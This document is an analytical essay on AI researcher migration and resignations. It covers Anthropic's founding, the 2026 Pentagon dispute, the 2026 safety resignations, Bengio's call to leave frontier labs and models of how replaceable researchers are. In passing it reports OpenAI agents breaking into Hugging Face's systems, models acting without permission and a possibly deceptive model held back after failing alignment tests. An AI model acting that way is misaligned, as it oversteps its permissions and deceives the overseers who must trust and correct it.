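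Critics of Anthropic make the same point disapprovingly. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, writes that OpenAI once attracted a lot of talent by being a non-profit, and that Anthropic now does the same by talking about safety. He says dozens of people work on making Anthropic's models more capable because they believe the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. That figure is his impression, but if he is even partly right, worries about AI have had the unusual effect of adding to the number of people who do frontier development in the United States. The increase comes from people who would otherwise have stayed out of frontier development, since researchers who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic were already part of the American total.

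Several other things explain Anthropic's rise at least as well. By the end of 2024, Amazon had committed $8 billion to it and Google more than $2 billion, and both supplied the chips it trained its models on. It concentrated early on programming, which turned out to be the most profitable use of language models. Its founders were also experts in scaling, the technique that mattered most. Two of them, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had led OpenAI's research on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve in a regular way as developers add data and computing power.

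That expertise is hard to separate from the founders' values. Someone who expects models to become very powerful simply by growing has a reason to fear them, and also a reason to start a company that makes them larger. Anthropic's founders held this belief before most of the field did, so their success may owe more to a correct forecast than to a moral position. The mission attracted staff and some of the early money, since Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries about AI risk, led the first investment round. Amazon's billions came later and had more to do with selling cloud services.

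OpenAI and Google were only three points behind Anthropic in December 2026 despite their quite different histories, so a lab can evidently get close to the top without a founding story like Anthropic's.

Anthropic's founding probably helped the United States less than it helped the company. Without Anthropic's model, the American lead over the best Chinese model on the December index would fall from eighteen points to fifteen. The founding probably added less than those three points, because the founders would otherwise have been improving OpenAI's models. But competition from Anthropic may have pushed OpenAI and Google to work faster, in which case the founding added more than three points.

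### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of the month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage, and Anthropic sued. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

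This time Anthropic itself refused, and its competitors' employees protested. Several hundred Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to hold to the same two limits. After a public backlash, OpenAI amended its agreement's wording on domestic surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March over how the company had made the deal. More than thirty OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in a court filing.

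The response was mild compared with what researchers said in 2019. Nearly a third had said that they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation worked on lethal autonomous weapons, and one senior departure is far fewer than a third of OpenAI's staff. The comparison is partly unfair to the respondents, because OpenAI maintained that its agreement kept humans responsible for the use of force, so many staff could reasonably think that the company had not crossed that line. It is also easier to say in a questionnaire that one would resign than to do it.

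OpenAI gained a large customer and lost a well-known engineer. Anthropic lost government business, though its stand may have made it more attractive to the researchers who signed the letter. The United States could still build the same models as before, but its ability to use them, the other half of the AI power balance, changed somewhat. The armed forces had fallen out with the company whose model would top the index in November, but they could turn to OpenAI, which was close behind. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 therefore had roughly the same effect on the Pentagon as Google's in 2018. It made good AI more expensive and harder to get, and another American supplier filled the gap.

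Washington had fewer substitutes this time, though, because only three American companies build models near the top of the index. If all three had refused, as the letter's signatories wanted, the government would have had to accept the limits, force the companies to comply, or use noticeably weaker models. A refusal by a few hundred researchers could matter to a country if it covered every company that can do the work, which is why the letter was addressed to two companies at once.

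### The safety resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 with a long post on social media. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced ahead because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

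Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but few people outside the field had noticed. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that Coxon's resignation drew more attention because of its timing. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and AI had produced a famous mathematical result, so the public was ready to be frightened. Two of Coxon's colleagues also backed him without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

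Politicians and executives responded quickly. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere called for new safety rules. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes chief executives of frontier companies calling for a slowdown in the same days. Coxon's resignation was not the only cause, since more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had already signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI development.

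Others left more quietly. Joe Benton published his reasons two weeks after leaving Anthropic's safety team, when he was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton blames competition, which he thinks pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", as Digital Market Reports reported that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

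The companies lost little of their ability to build models. Anthropic took first place on the index two months after Coxon left, and OpenAI was already training a model that it expected to be much stronger than its best public one. Two of the three men worked on safety and reporting, so their absence would affect the quality of tests and reports before it affected a model's score. Both companies did pause some training to investigate incidents in which their models had acted without permission. According to Nolan, this was partly a response to staff concern, but the incidents alone would have been reason enough.

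The resignations had more effect through politics than through the loss of staff. A rule that slowed American labs would affect the balance between countries far more than the absence of three people. Whether it helped China would depend on whether China accepted a similar rule and how far behind its labs were by then.

Anthropic has also changed since the first researchers chose it on moral grounds. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that it has dropped a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. By September the company had filed for a stock-market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. Someone who joined in 2022 because of the company's caution may now have less reason to stay, but her shares may also have made leaving much more expensive.

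### Moves within one country

Most of these moves kept the researcher in the United States. Anthropic's founders and Leike went from one San Francisco company to another, as Coxon did before he resigned, and METR is across the bay in Berkeley. When Google gave up Maven, the work went to other American firms. By Epoch AI's method, none of these changes counts as a gain or loss for the United States.

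A researcher who objects to one lab's conduct can usually find an acceptable employer nearby, without moving her family or learning a language. Researchers choosing between American labs also weigh safety, secrecy and military contracts, and moving to China would seldom resolve those concerns. Visa rules also encourage moves between American labs, because a foreigner on an H-1B who resigns on principle needs a new sponsor quickly. She has a strong reason to arrange a job at a rival lab first and is less likely to leave without one. Citizens and green-card holders therefore probably account for a disproportionately large share of resignations by people with no new job, which reveal the most about values.

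Values could matter more in the choice between countries if they made foreigners unwilling to work for American companies at all, or if national loyalty and moral objections favored the same choice. For example, a researcher in Paris might turn down an American lab because of its military contracts and stay in Europe. Migration counts would not include her because she never moved.

### Bengio's case for leaving

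Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, had earlier spoken out against military uses of AI. In October 2026 he went further in an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. In Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he admits that he long played down the risks of his own research because he wanted to keep doing it. His argument has five premises:

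1. Companies are building AI systems that nobody yet knows how to control, and no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable.
2. Safety work inside these companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model.
3. The race is no justification, because neither the United States nor China, and none of the companies, is ready to build such AI safely.
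4. Governments are unlikely to regulate in time.
5. There is a safer path outside the companies, and it lacks time and people.

Yoshua Bengio concludes that people who put safety first should leave their employers. The alternatives he has in mind include LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

Many of the people he addresses accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they draw different conclusions from it. Hubinger puts the chance above 10 per cent and says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. "No level of risk is acceptable" is clear guidance for someone whose departure would remove the risk. It is much less useful to someone who expects the companies to go on without her, because she has to decide which of two risky futures is worse.

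The evidence is mixed on whether safety staff can restrain a company from inside. Coxon, whom Bengio quotes, described a kind of fatalism among colleagues who keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as they can. Anthropic dropped its pledge while people like Hubinger were on the staff. But in September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done badly in alignment tests, Reuters reported that month, and safety staff presumably designed and ran those tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision delayed the company by only weeks, though it may have kept a deceptive model from the public.

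Bengio concedes that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public. His letter would be stronger if it argued that a researcher does more good outside than she would inside, and his critics mostly criticize him for not making that argument.

Yair Halberstadt replies in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026) that an equally good engineer who doesn't care about the risk of extinction will fill any empty post at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The company, he argues, then builds its models just as fast and has one fewer person who might object. If replacements are less capable, though, departures would slow the lab, which Bengio would welcome.

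Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, objects on strategic grounds to what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the view that worried employees, companies and even countries should stop whether or not others do. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his argument before criticizing it. Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it will probably fail. In that case, he argues, the best remaining hope is that careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe, which they can't do if their careful employees have left.

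Mowshowitz accepts that this is a serious point, and that stopping, in its extreme forms, could hurt a careful company's chances. He doubts that it holds for one additional researcher. A capabilities researcher who stays at a careful lab also helps to bring dangerous AI closer, and a public resignation makes a pause more likely. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticizes the strategy of staying ahead. He thinks that in practice it amounts to the openly nationalist plan to win the race, because under both the good side tries to build dangerous AI before the bad side does. Both do depend on speed, but they differ if the lab that stays ahead actually uses its lead for safety, when the time comes, rather than to dominate others.

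The effect of the advice depends largely on how many people follow it. People took Coxon's warning seriously partly because Hubinger and Marks were still at Anthropic and could confirm it. If they had resigned too, the first week's headlines might have been larger, but nobody of their standing would have been left inside to argue. Each further resignation removes a larger share of the remaining restraint and probably attracts less attention than the last. A few departures may therefore do some good where a general exodus of safety staff would do harm, unless the exodus were large enough to stop the company from working. Halberstadt's advice fits this fairly well. He suggests that people state publicly, before they join, what would make them resign, and then coordinate with colleagues if it happens.

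Moral choices could change a country's position only through an exodus on that scale. Researchers who left the United States to join Bengio's LawZero in Montreal wouldn't give either country a new frontier lab, because LawZero isn't trying to build the most capable model. The July letter's 1,300 signatories give some idea of how many people might resign. In 2019, 31 per cent of conference authors said they would resign or threaten to over autonomous weapons, and the same share of the signatories would be about 400 people. At Google in 2018, about a dozen of more than 3,000 signatories resigned, and at that rate about five of the July signatories would.

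## Whether a departing researcher can be replaced

Bengio and his critics disagree largely about how much of a departing researcher's work others would do in her place.

A researcher's average contribution is the output of her lab or country divided by the number of researchers there. Her marginal contribution is the difference between what the lab achieves with her and what it would achieve without her, once everyone else has adjusted. Replaceability is the share of her own work that others would have done anyway. If *g* is the work she does herself and *m* is her marginal contribution,

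replaceability = 1 − *m* ÷ *g*

A departing researcher's replaceability is 1 if others do all the work she would have done, and 0 if all of it is lost. It falls below 0 if her colleagues also get less done without her.

### An ordinary engineer

Suppose a lab's 500 researchers do 1,000 units of useful work a year, and an engineer who does the average 2 units resigns. Her manager moves someone to her project from the least promising one, where he would have produced 0.5 units a year. Finding and training a newcomer to take his old place takes six months, so the lab loses 0.25 units of work. The engineer's replaceability is therefore 1 − 0.25 ÷ 2, or about 88 per cent.

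Halberstadt argues that an equally good engineer will fill any empty post at a frontier lab, which implies 100 per cent replaceability. He may be nearly right about ordinary engineers. But the new hire usually leaves another job. If he comes from a rival lab across town, that lab now has a vacancy, and vacancies keep opening until a lab hires someone who wasn't doing frontier work before, such as a new graduate or an engineer from abroad. A country therefore loses a little more than the company does, especially if its visa rules keep out the foreigners who would have filled the last vacancy.

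If the engineer moves to a rival country, the gap between the two countries changes by her old lab's loss plus her new lab's gain. The gain can be much larger than the loss. For example, she may leave behind a hundred colleagues who know how to train a large model and join a lab where no one else does.

### A leader who takes colleagues along

Suppose two engineers at a lab know how to rescue a training run that has crashed. If one leaves, the other can do it and the lab loses almost nothing, so each has a marginal contribution near zero. If both leave, the lab may lose weeks to the next crash. Adding up individual marginal contributions therefore understates what a lab loses when a group leaves, and a respected leader is most likely to take a group with her.

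Groups have left OpenAI to start new labs at least twice. Anthropic's founders left at the end of 2020, and in 2025 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab with several former colleagues. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which maps the movement of people between frontier labs, reports that the Thinking Machines founders had spent an average of three to four years at OpenAI. Yet OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after the first group left and still builds one of the best models. It might have been further ahead if they had all stayed. But a lab that is always hiring gets practice at replacing people, and OpenAI had the money to do it.

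A leader's departure probably hurts her juniors and closest collaborators most. *Peer Effects in Science* studies German scientists whose colleagues the Nazi government dismissed. Professors' output depended heavily on the quality of their co-authors but not on the quality of the rest of their department, while doctoral students did worse in weakened departments. If a departing leader takes her collaborators with her, they avoid this loss, but the lab may have nobody left who can continue the project.

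A lab that hires a departing researcher gains knowledge as well as labour, which economists call "learning by hiring". *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence that firms acquire technical know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that have it, and infers that where a company's AI staff come from may matter as well as how many it has. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), which uses 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023, finds that recruits from flat, lean firms raise their new employers' productivity most. If so, a departing leader also takes her old lab's way of working with her.

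Pay is some evidence that companies think certain people are hard to replace. *AI Spillover is Different* cites reports that Meta offered leading researchers $200 million to $500 million each in 2025, which would make little sense if someone nearly as good were available for $2 million. But those offers reflect a researcher's value to Meta, including the harm her departure does to a competitor, and the United States gains nothing from that harm if the competitor is American. Meta may also have overpaid, since a year and a half later it had no model near the top of the index. Its layoffs of more than 600 people from its AI division in October 2025 are poor evidence about star researchers because they spared the team it had just recruited, though the same study treats them as a sign that talent alone isn't enough.

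### A founder: Yang Zhilin

Of the ten researchers in Carnegie's hundred who went back to China, Yang Zhilin has had the most visible effect. He graduated first in his class at Tsinghua and finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in four years. There he led the work on XLNet, an improved way of training language models, and the paper has more than 10,000 citations.

Sheehan and Zhuang date Zhilin Yang's return to China to 2023, when he founded Moonshot AI, but The Wire China (2025) dates it to 2019. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because by 2021 his first start-up, Recurrent AI, was working with Huawei on a large Chinese language model. He therefore left before the 2020 proclamation and the pandemic. An easier visa would probably not have kept him, since his doctoral adviser, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, recalls that he had several openings at American companies but was "quite determined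 to go back and build a start-up" (Combs, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says*).

Yang was almost irreplaceable to Moonshot, which would not exist without him. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the company's valuation reached $50 billion this year. If he had taken the job at Apple, China would have lost much less than that. His three co-founders, also Tsinghua graduates, could have joined or started another Chinese lab. Alibaba and Tencent, which both invested in Moonshot, could have funded other labs. Engineers at Moonshot told The Wire China that their K2 model relied heavily on DeepSeek's, so a Chinese rival already had much of the method.

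Yang's own career also shows how much depended on timing. Recurrent AI raised nearly $100 million but never became a frontier lab. He was presumably about as able in 2020 as in 2023, but by 2023 ChatGPT had appeared, and he believed that good data, computing infrastructure and effective training methods had finally come together.

Moonshot's models were still very good. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, while noting that more and more Chinese companies were working at the same level. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in tests of front-end coding. The headline was an overstatement, since British and American government testers found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking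 tasks in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One estimate of Yang's marginal contribution to China is Moonshot's lead over the next-best Chinese lab. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder reports that the British institute had put open models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind, and that K3's hacking results fitted this range. If China's best model without Moonshot had stayed eight months behind, Moonshot brought the country one to four months closer. This estimate is rough because the two agencies use different tests. It probably also overstates Yang's contribution, because other Chinese labs released stronger models by the summer and Moonshot's staff would have been working for some of those labs.

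Some of his contribution also went to the United States. The San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor acknowledges that it built one of its top products on Moonshot's K2.5 (O'Brien, 2026, *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*).

### Dismissed professors and bombed laboratories

No one can observe how the 2020s would have gone without Yang. Comparing strong departments with weak ones can't separate the effect of people from that of buildings or reputation, because good scientists gather in good departments, and good departments attract money for equipment. But governments have sometimes removed scientists for reasons unrelated to their research, and economists can study what happened next.

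Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, avoided this problem by studying two disasters that hit German and Austrian universities unevenly. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or politically suspect, including 15 per cent of physicists, 14 per cent of chemists and 19 per cent of mathematicians by 1940. The University of Heidelberg lost 60 per cent of its mathematicians but no physicists. Between 1942 and 1945 Allied bombers, often flying at night and with poor aim, destroyed some science buildings and missed others. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing depended on whether a department was about to improve or decline.

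He measured every department's papers in leading journals at seven dates from 1926 to 1980 and estimated an equation of this form:

output of department *d* in year *t* = *a*(*d*) + *b*(*t*) + *h*(*t*) × share of scientists dismissed + *k*(*t*) × share of buildings destroyed + chance

The term *a*(*d*) accounts for permanent differences between departments, and *b*(*t*) for anything that affected all departments in a given year, such as the war. The remaining terms, *h* and *k*, are the effects of losing people and buildings. They can differ from year to year, so they show how long each effect lasted.

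| | Dismissals | Bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run fall in output from a 10% loss | 0.21 standard deviations | 0.05 standard deviations |
| Recovery | None by 1980 | Complete by 1961 |
| Leading-journal papers lost by affected departments | 9,576 (33.5%) | 1,028 (5.7%) |

Waldinger concludes that the dismissals contributed about nine times as much as the bombs to the decline of German science. That ratio reflects how many people and buildings Germany lost, and it counts the dismissals' damage from 1933 but the bombs' only from 1944. In the short run, losing a given percentage of scientists did about four times as much damage as losing the same percentage of buildings.

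Losing a scientist in the top 5 per cent lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for losing a scientist of any rank. The damage lasted mainly because departments that lost their stars hired weaker people afterwards. The dismissed scientists' own 1,181 papers in the leading journals made up an eighth of what their departments lost. Taken at face value, that gives a replaceability of about minus 7, meaning that for each paper lost from a dismissed scientist, the department lost about seven others.

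The figure probably exaggerates Germany's loss because it compares departments. If a gifted young physicist chose Heidelberg because another university had lost its best people, the gap between the two would widen, but the country would lose nothing. Even so, the departments that lost researchers did not catch up in 45 years, which makes it hard to believe that someone equally good always fills the post.

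The quick recovery from bombing is weaker evidence that equipment matters little than it may seem. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) points out that the finding fits generic equipment, which a university can buy again. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) also presents the loss of people as the main cause of the fall in Ukrainian research since the Russian invasion. Neither case involved a machine that only a few suppliers could make.

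### Émigré chemists and Soviet mathematicians

Economists can also use the dismissals to study the countries that took the scientists in. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) asked in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* whether Americans then invented more in the émigrés' fields.

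"German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention" compares 166 classes of invention in which German chemists had American patents. Sixty of these contained a patent by an émigré, and 106 contained patents only by other German chemists. Comparing the two groups controls for general growth in the fields where Germans were strong. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31 per cent more in the émigrés' classes than in the others.

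To rule out the possibility that the émigrés had chosen fields that were about to boom, Moser and colleagues predicted their fields from the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when nobody was choosing a field with exile in mind. The estimated rise then grew to 71 per cent, which suggests the émigrés had ended up in less promising fields, perhaps because anti-Semitic employers kept them out of better ones. The estimates fell most when they allowed each class its own earlier trend, so the true effect may be smaller than either figure.

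Only 13 of the 26 émigrés took out American patents, and their 157 patents were far too few to explain the rise in patenting in their fields. American inventors already in those fields didn't become more productive. New inventors entered, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The émigrés' co-inventors, and their co-inventors' co-inventors, remained unusually active in the 1950s.

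Borjas and Doran found almost the reverse in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. After 1992 about a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Decades of isolation had given the two countries different specialities. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American one on integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. Hardly anyone had expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their subjects to avoid Soviet competition. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans in the fields where Soviets specialised with Americans in other fields, before and after the Soviet mathematicians arrived.

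The Americans in Soviet-style fields published less, wrote fewer outstanding papers and more often moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. Between 1992 and 2008, the average émigré published 20 more papers than the average American. But the émigrés' papers roughly replaced the ones Americans no longer wrote, so the total hardly grew. Their average contribution to American mathematics was high, but their marginal contribution to its total output was close to zero.

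The most likely explanation for the difference is that chemistry had more room to grow than mathematics. The chemists brought knowledge that Americans lacked, and their field could take on new inventors. The mathematicians competed for a limited number of university posts and journal pages, at a time when 12 per cent of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed.

### Qian Xuesen and Joseph Rotblat

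The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He lost his American security clearance in 1950, and immigration officials ordered his deportation. He reached China in 1955 and a year later became head of its new missile research academy.

His departure had little effect on American rocketry, so his replaceability for the United States was close to 1. The country had many other rocket engineers, including the Germans it had brought over after the war, and its first intercontinental missile entered service in 1959.

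Replacing Qian would have been much harder in China than in the United States, but not impossible. Mao's government had decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955, months before Qian arrived, and would have wanted missiles to carry it. The Soviet Union supplied a missile to copy, and Chinese engineers launched their version in November 1960, after the Soviet advisers had left. Most of the scientists whom China later honoured for its bomb, missiles and first satellite had also studied abroad. Qian seems to have helped China build better missiles, and build them sooner, perhaps by several years, but China would probably have built missiles without him.

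Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He returned to Liverpool at the end of that year, after learning that Germany had given up its effort. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, and there is no sign that his absence delayed it. He had agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, so his departure, unlike Coxon's public resignation, couldn't persuade any of them to follow.

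Rotblat had more influence after he left the Manhattan Project. In 1957 he helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he ran them for years. The conferences helped prepare the ground for the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Others could have organised such meetings, and Bertrand Russell had already issued the manifesto that led to them. But Rotblat, who had been easy to replace on the bomb project, was probably harder to replace at Pugwash, because few physicists had his standing, which came partly from having left.

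### Is the group small, and is it scarce?

Premise 1 is that a small, scarce group of researchers moves the frontier. The German evidence supports the claim that the group is small. The dismissed physicists were 15 per cent of the profession but had received 64 per cent of the citations to its pre-1933 papers, and losing a top scientist did several times the damage of losing an ordinary one. Borjas and Doran cite more recent research by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, which found that superstar scientists' co-authors became much less productive after the star died.

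AI is different because large teams build it. OpenAI credited hundreds of people on GPT-5, and most of them do specialised work that a colleague can learn. But the few people who decide what to build are more valuable when teams are large and compute is expensive. Suppose a training run costs $500 million and a good research director raises its chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent. Her judgement on that run is worth $50 million.

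Waldinger's finding about hiring probably applies to AI labs too, since good researchers want to work with other good ones. But the damage probably wouldn't last 45 years. A German professor held his chair for decades, so one weak appointment blocked the post for a generation, while people at frontier labs often move on after a few years and the labs refill their posts within months. Waldinger's comparison of people with buildings also doesn't settle whether researchers matter more than compute, because a bombed university could buy new microscopes, but China can't freely buy the most advanced American chips.

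If a lab's chips are already fully in use, a new researcher can run an experiment only by displacing someone else's, much as an émigré Soviet mathematician took a post that an American would have had. Her marginal contribution is then how much better her experiment is than the one it displaces. A lab with idle chips or a new field to explore is closer to the case of the chemists, where newcomers add to total output.

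The word "scarce" is harder to defend, because AI results spread fast. A lab's lead from one researcher's discovery lasts until rivals find it themselves or copy it, whichever comes first. If nobody else would have found it for three years but rivals can copy it in six months, the lead lasts six months. The émigré chemists' American collaborators began patenting heavily in the new fields only after 1940, seven years after the dismissals began. Chinese open models, by contrast, trail the American frontier by less than a year. A group can stay ahead if it keeps making discoveries, but that depends more on a steady supply of good people than on any particular person.

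How scarce a researcher's skills are also depends on the country. When Qian returned to China in 1955, hardly anyone there had built a large rocket. A Chinese researcher who goes home from California in 2026 joins more than four thousand of the NeurIPS authors whom Ma and Yang traced. Even a very good one adds less to China's position than Qian did.

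## Researchers, computing power and copied knowledge

By the Carnegie Endowment's count, 41 per cent of authors at the leading AI conference work in China and 34 per cent in the United States. Yet in early December 2026 the three highest-ranked models were all American, and the best Chinese model ranked twelfth. Part of this mismatch arises because many of China's authors are students and researchers at American frontier labs publish little. But the two countries have roughly equal numbers of researchers even when students are excluded, so this doesn't fully explain the American lead in models. Premise 5 is that shifts in where researchers live are large enough, relative to compute and money, to change who leads. Whether it holds therefore depends on how much each input contributes.

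### A formula with two inputs

Economists use a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. One of the simplest, applied to AI research, is

output = compute^*a* × researchers^(1−*a*)

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters. One per cent more compute raises output by *a* per cent, and one per cent more researchers raises it by 1−*a* per cent, so doubling both doubles output.

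Company spending gives some idea of *a*. A sensible lab would shift money between salaries and compute until an extra dollar produced as much in either, and at that point compute's share of the budget equals *a*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models, which puts *a* at about two thirds. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from serving customers, which gives 0.59. A value of 0.6 is therefore reasonable.

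For compute, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, or one seventh of the American amount. Customs records may miss some smuggled chips, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so the illustration below gives China one fifth. With researchers in the ratio 41 to 34, China's output relative to America's is

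0.2^0.6 × (41 ÷ 34)^0.4 = 0.38 × 1.08 = 0.41

China's larger number of researchers raises its output by 8 per cent, but its shortage of chips lowers it by 62 per cent. At this ratio of compute, China would need about eleven times as many researchers as the United States to match US output.

If a tenth of China's researchers moved to the United States, the ratio of researchers in China to those in the United States would become 36.9 to 38.1, and China's output would fall from 0.41 to 0.38 of America's. The move would include more than 1,000 of the 2025 conference's authors, far more than any visa rule has plausibly caused to leave. A 14 per cent cut in China's relative supply of compute would lower its relative output by the same amount.

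These fractions are easier to judge when converted to time. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort at the leading labs, counting people and chips together, has been tripling every year. At that rate, a country with 0.41 of the leader's output is about ten months behind, and one with 0.38 is about eleven months behind. So losing a tenth of its researchers would set China back roughly a month. The actual lag has averaged seven months on Epoch AI's index, close enough to suggest that the formula is at least plausible.

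The formula treats all researchers as equal, but under premise 1 they are not. If the tenth who leave are the best tenth and do half of the country's useful research, the researcher ratio falls to 20.5 against 54.5, China's output falls to 0.26, and the lag grows from ten months to fifteen. Migration then matters much more. But the top tenth of a profession has seldom left a country at once unless a government drove it out.

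### When researchers can't replace chips

In the simple formula, enough clever people can always make up for missing chips. That may be wrong. An idea for training a model is only a guess until somebody tests it, and a test takes compute however good the idea. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. At 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. At 1, the simple formula holds. Above 1, they replace each other easily. With American compute and researchers both set to 1, the general formula is

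output = (*a* × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−*a*) × researchers^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Putting the same illustrative numbers into it gives these results.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | China's output (America = 1) | After a tenth of China's researchers move | Lag in months, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 18, 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 13, 14 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 10, 11 |
| 2.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 7, 8 |

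If researchers are a poorer substitute for chips, China is further behind and migration changes its position less. When σ is 0.5, losing a tenth of its researchers lowers China's output by only about 1 per cent, because the remaining researchers were already short of compute. The United States gains more than 4 per cent from the same people because it has chips for them to use. Premise 2 is that a country gains from the researchers who work inside it, and on these numbers the gain depends heavily on the equipment available to them there.

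Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, for AI research. They collected 27 observations of headcounts, wages, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, and the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher. This suggests that the two inputs are good substitutes, and Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ was 2.58.

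Whitfill and Wu then counted realistic experiments, those near the size of the newest model, instead of raw compute. These had become more expensive even as chips became cheaper, because frontier models grew so fast. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for drivers and buses.

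The two estimates are at opposite ends of the table, and the second has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, at every company and in every year. This makes the number of possible frontier experiments constant, so the estimate reflects little more than changes in headcount. The ratio is also doubtful. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its $5 billion research and development compute in 2024, which leaves nine tenths for experiments and other work. Whitfill and Wu are cautious about both estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes them both, call the findings inconclusive.

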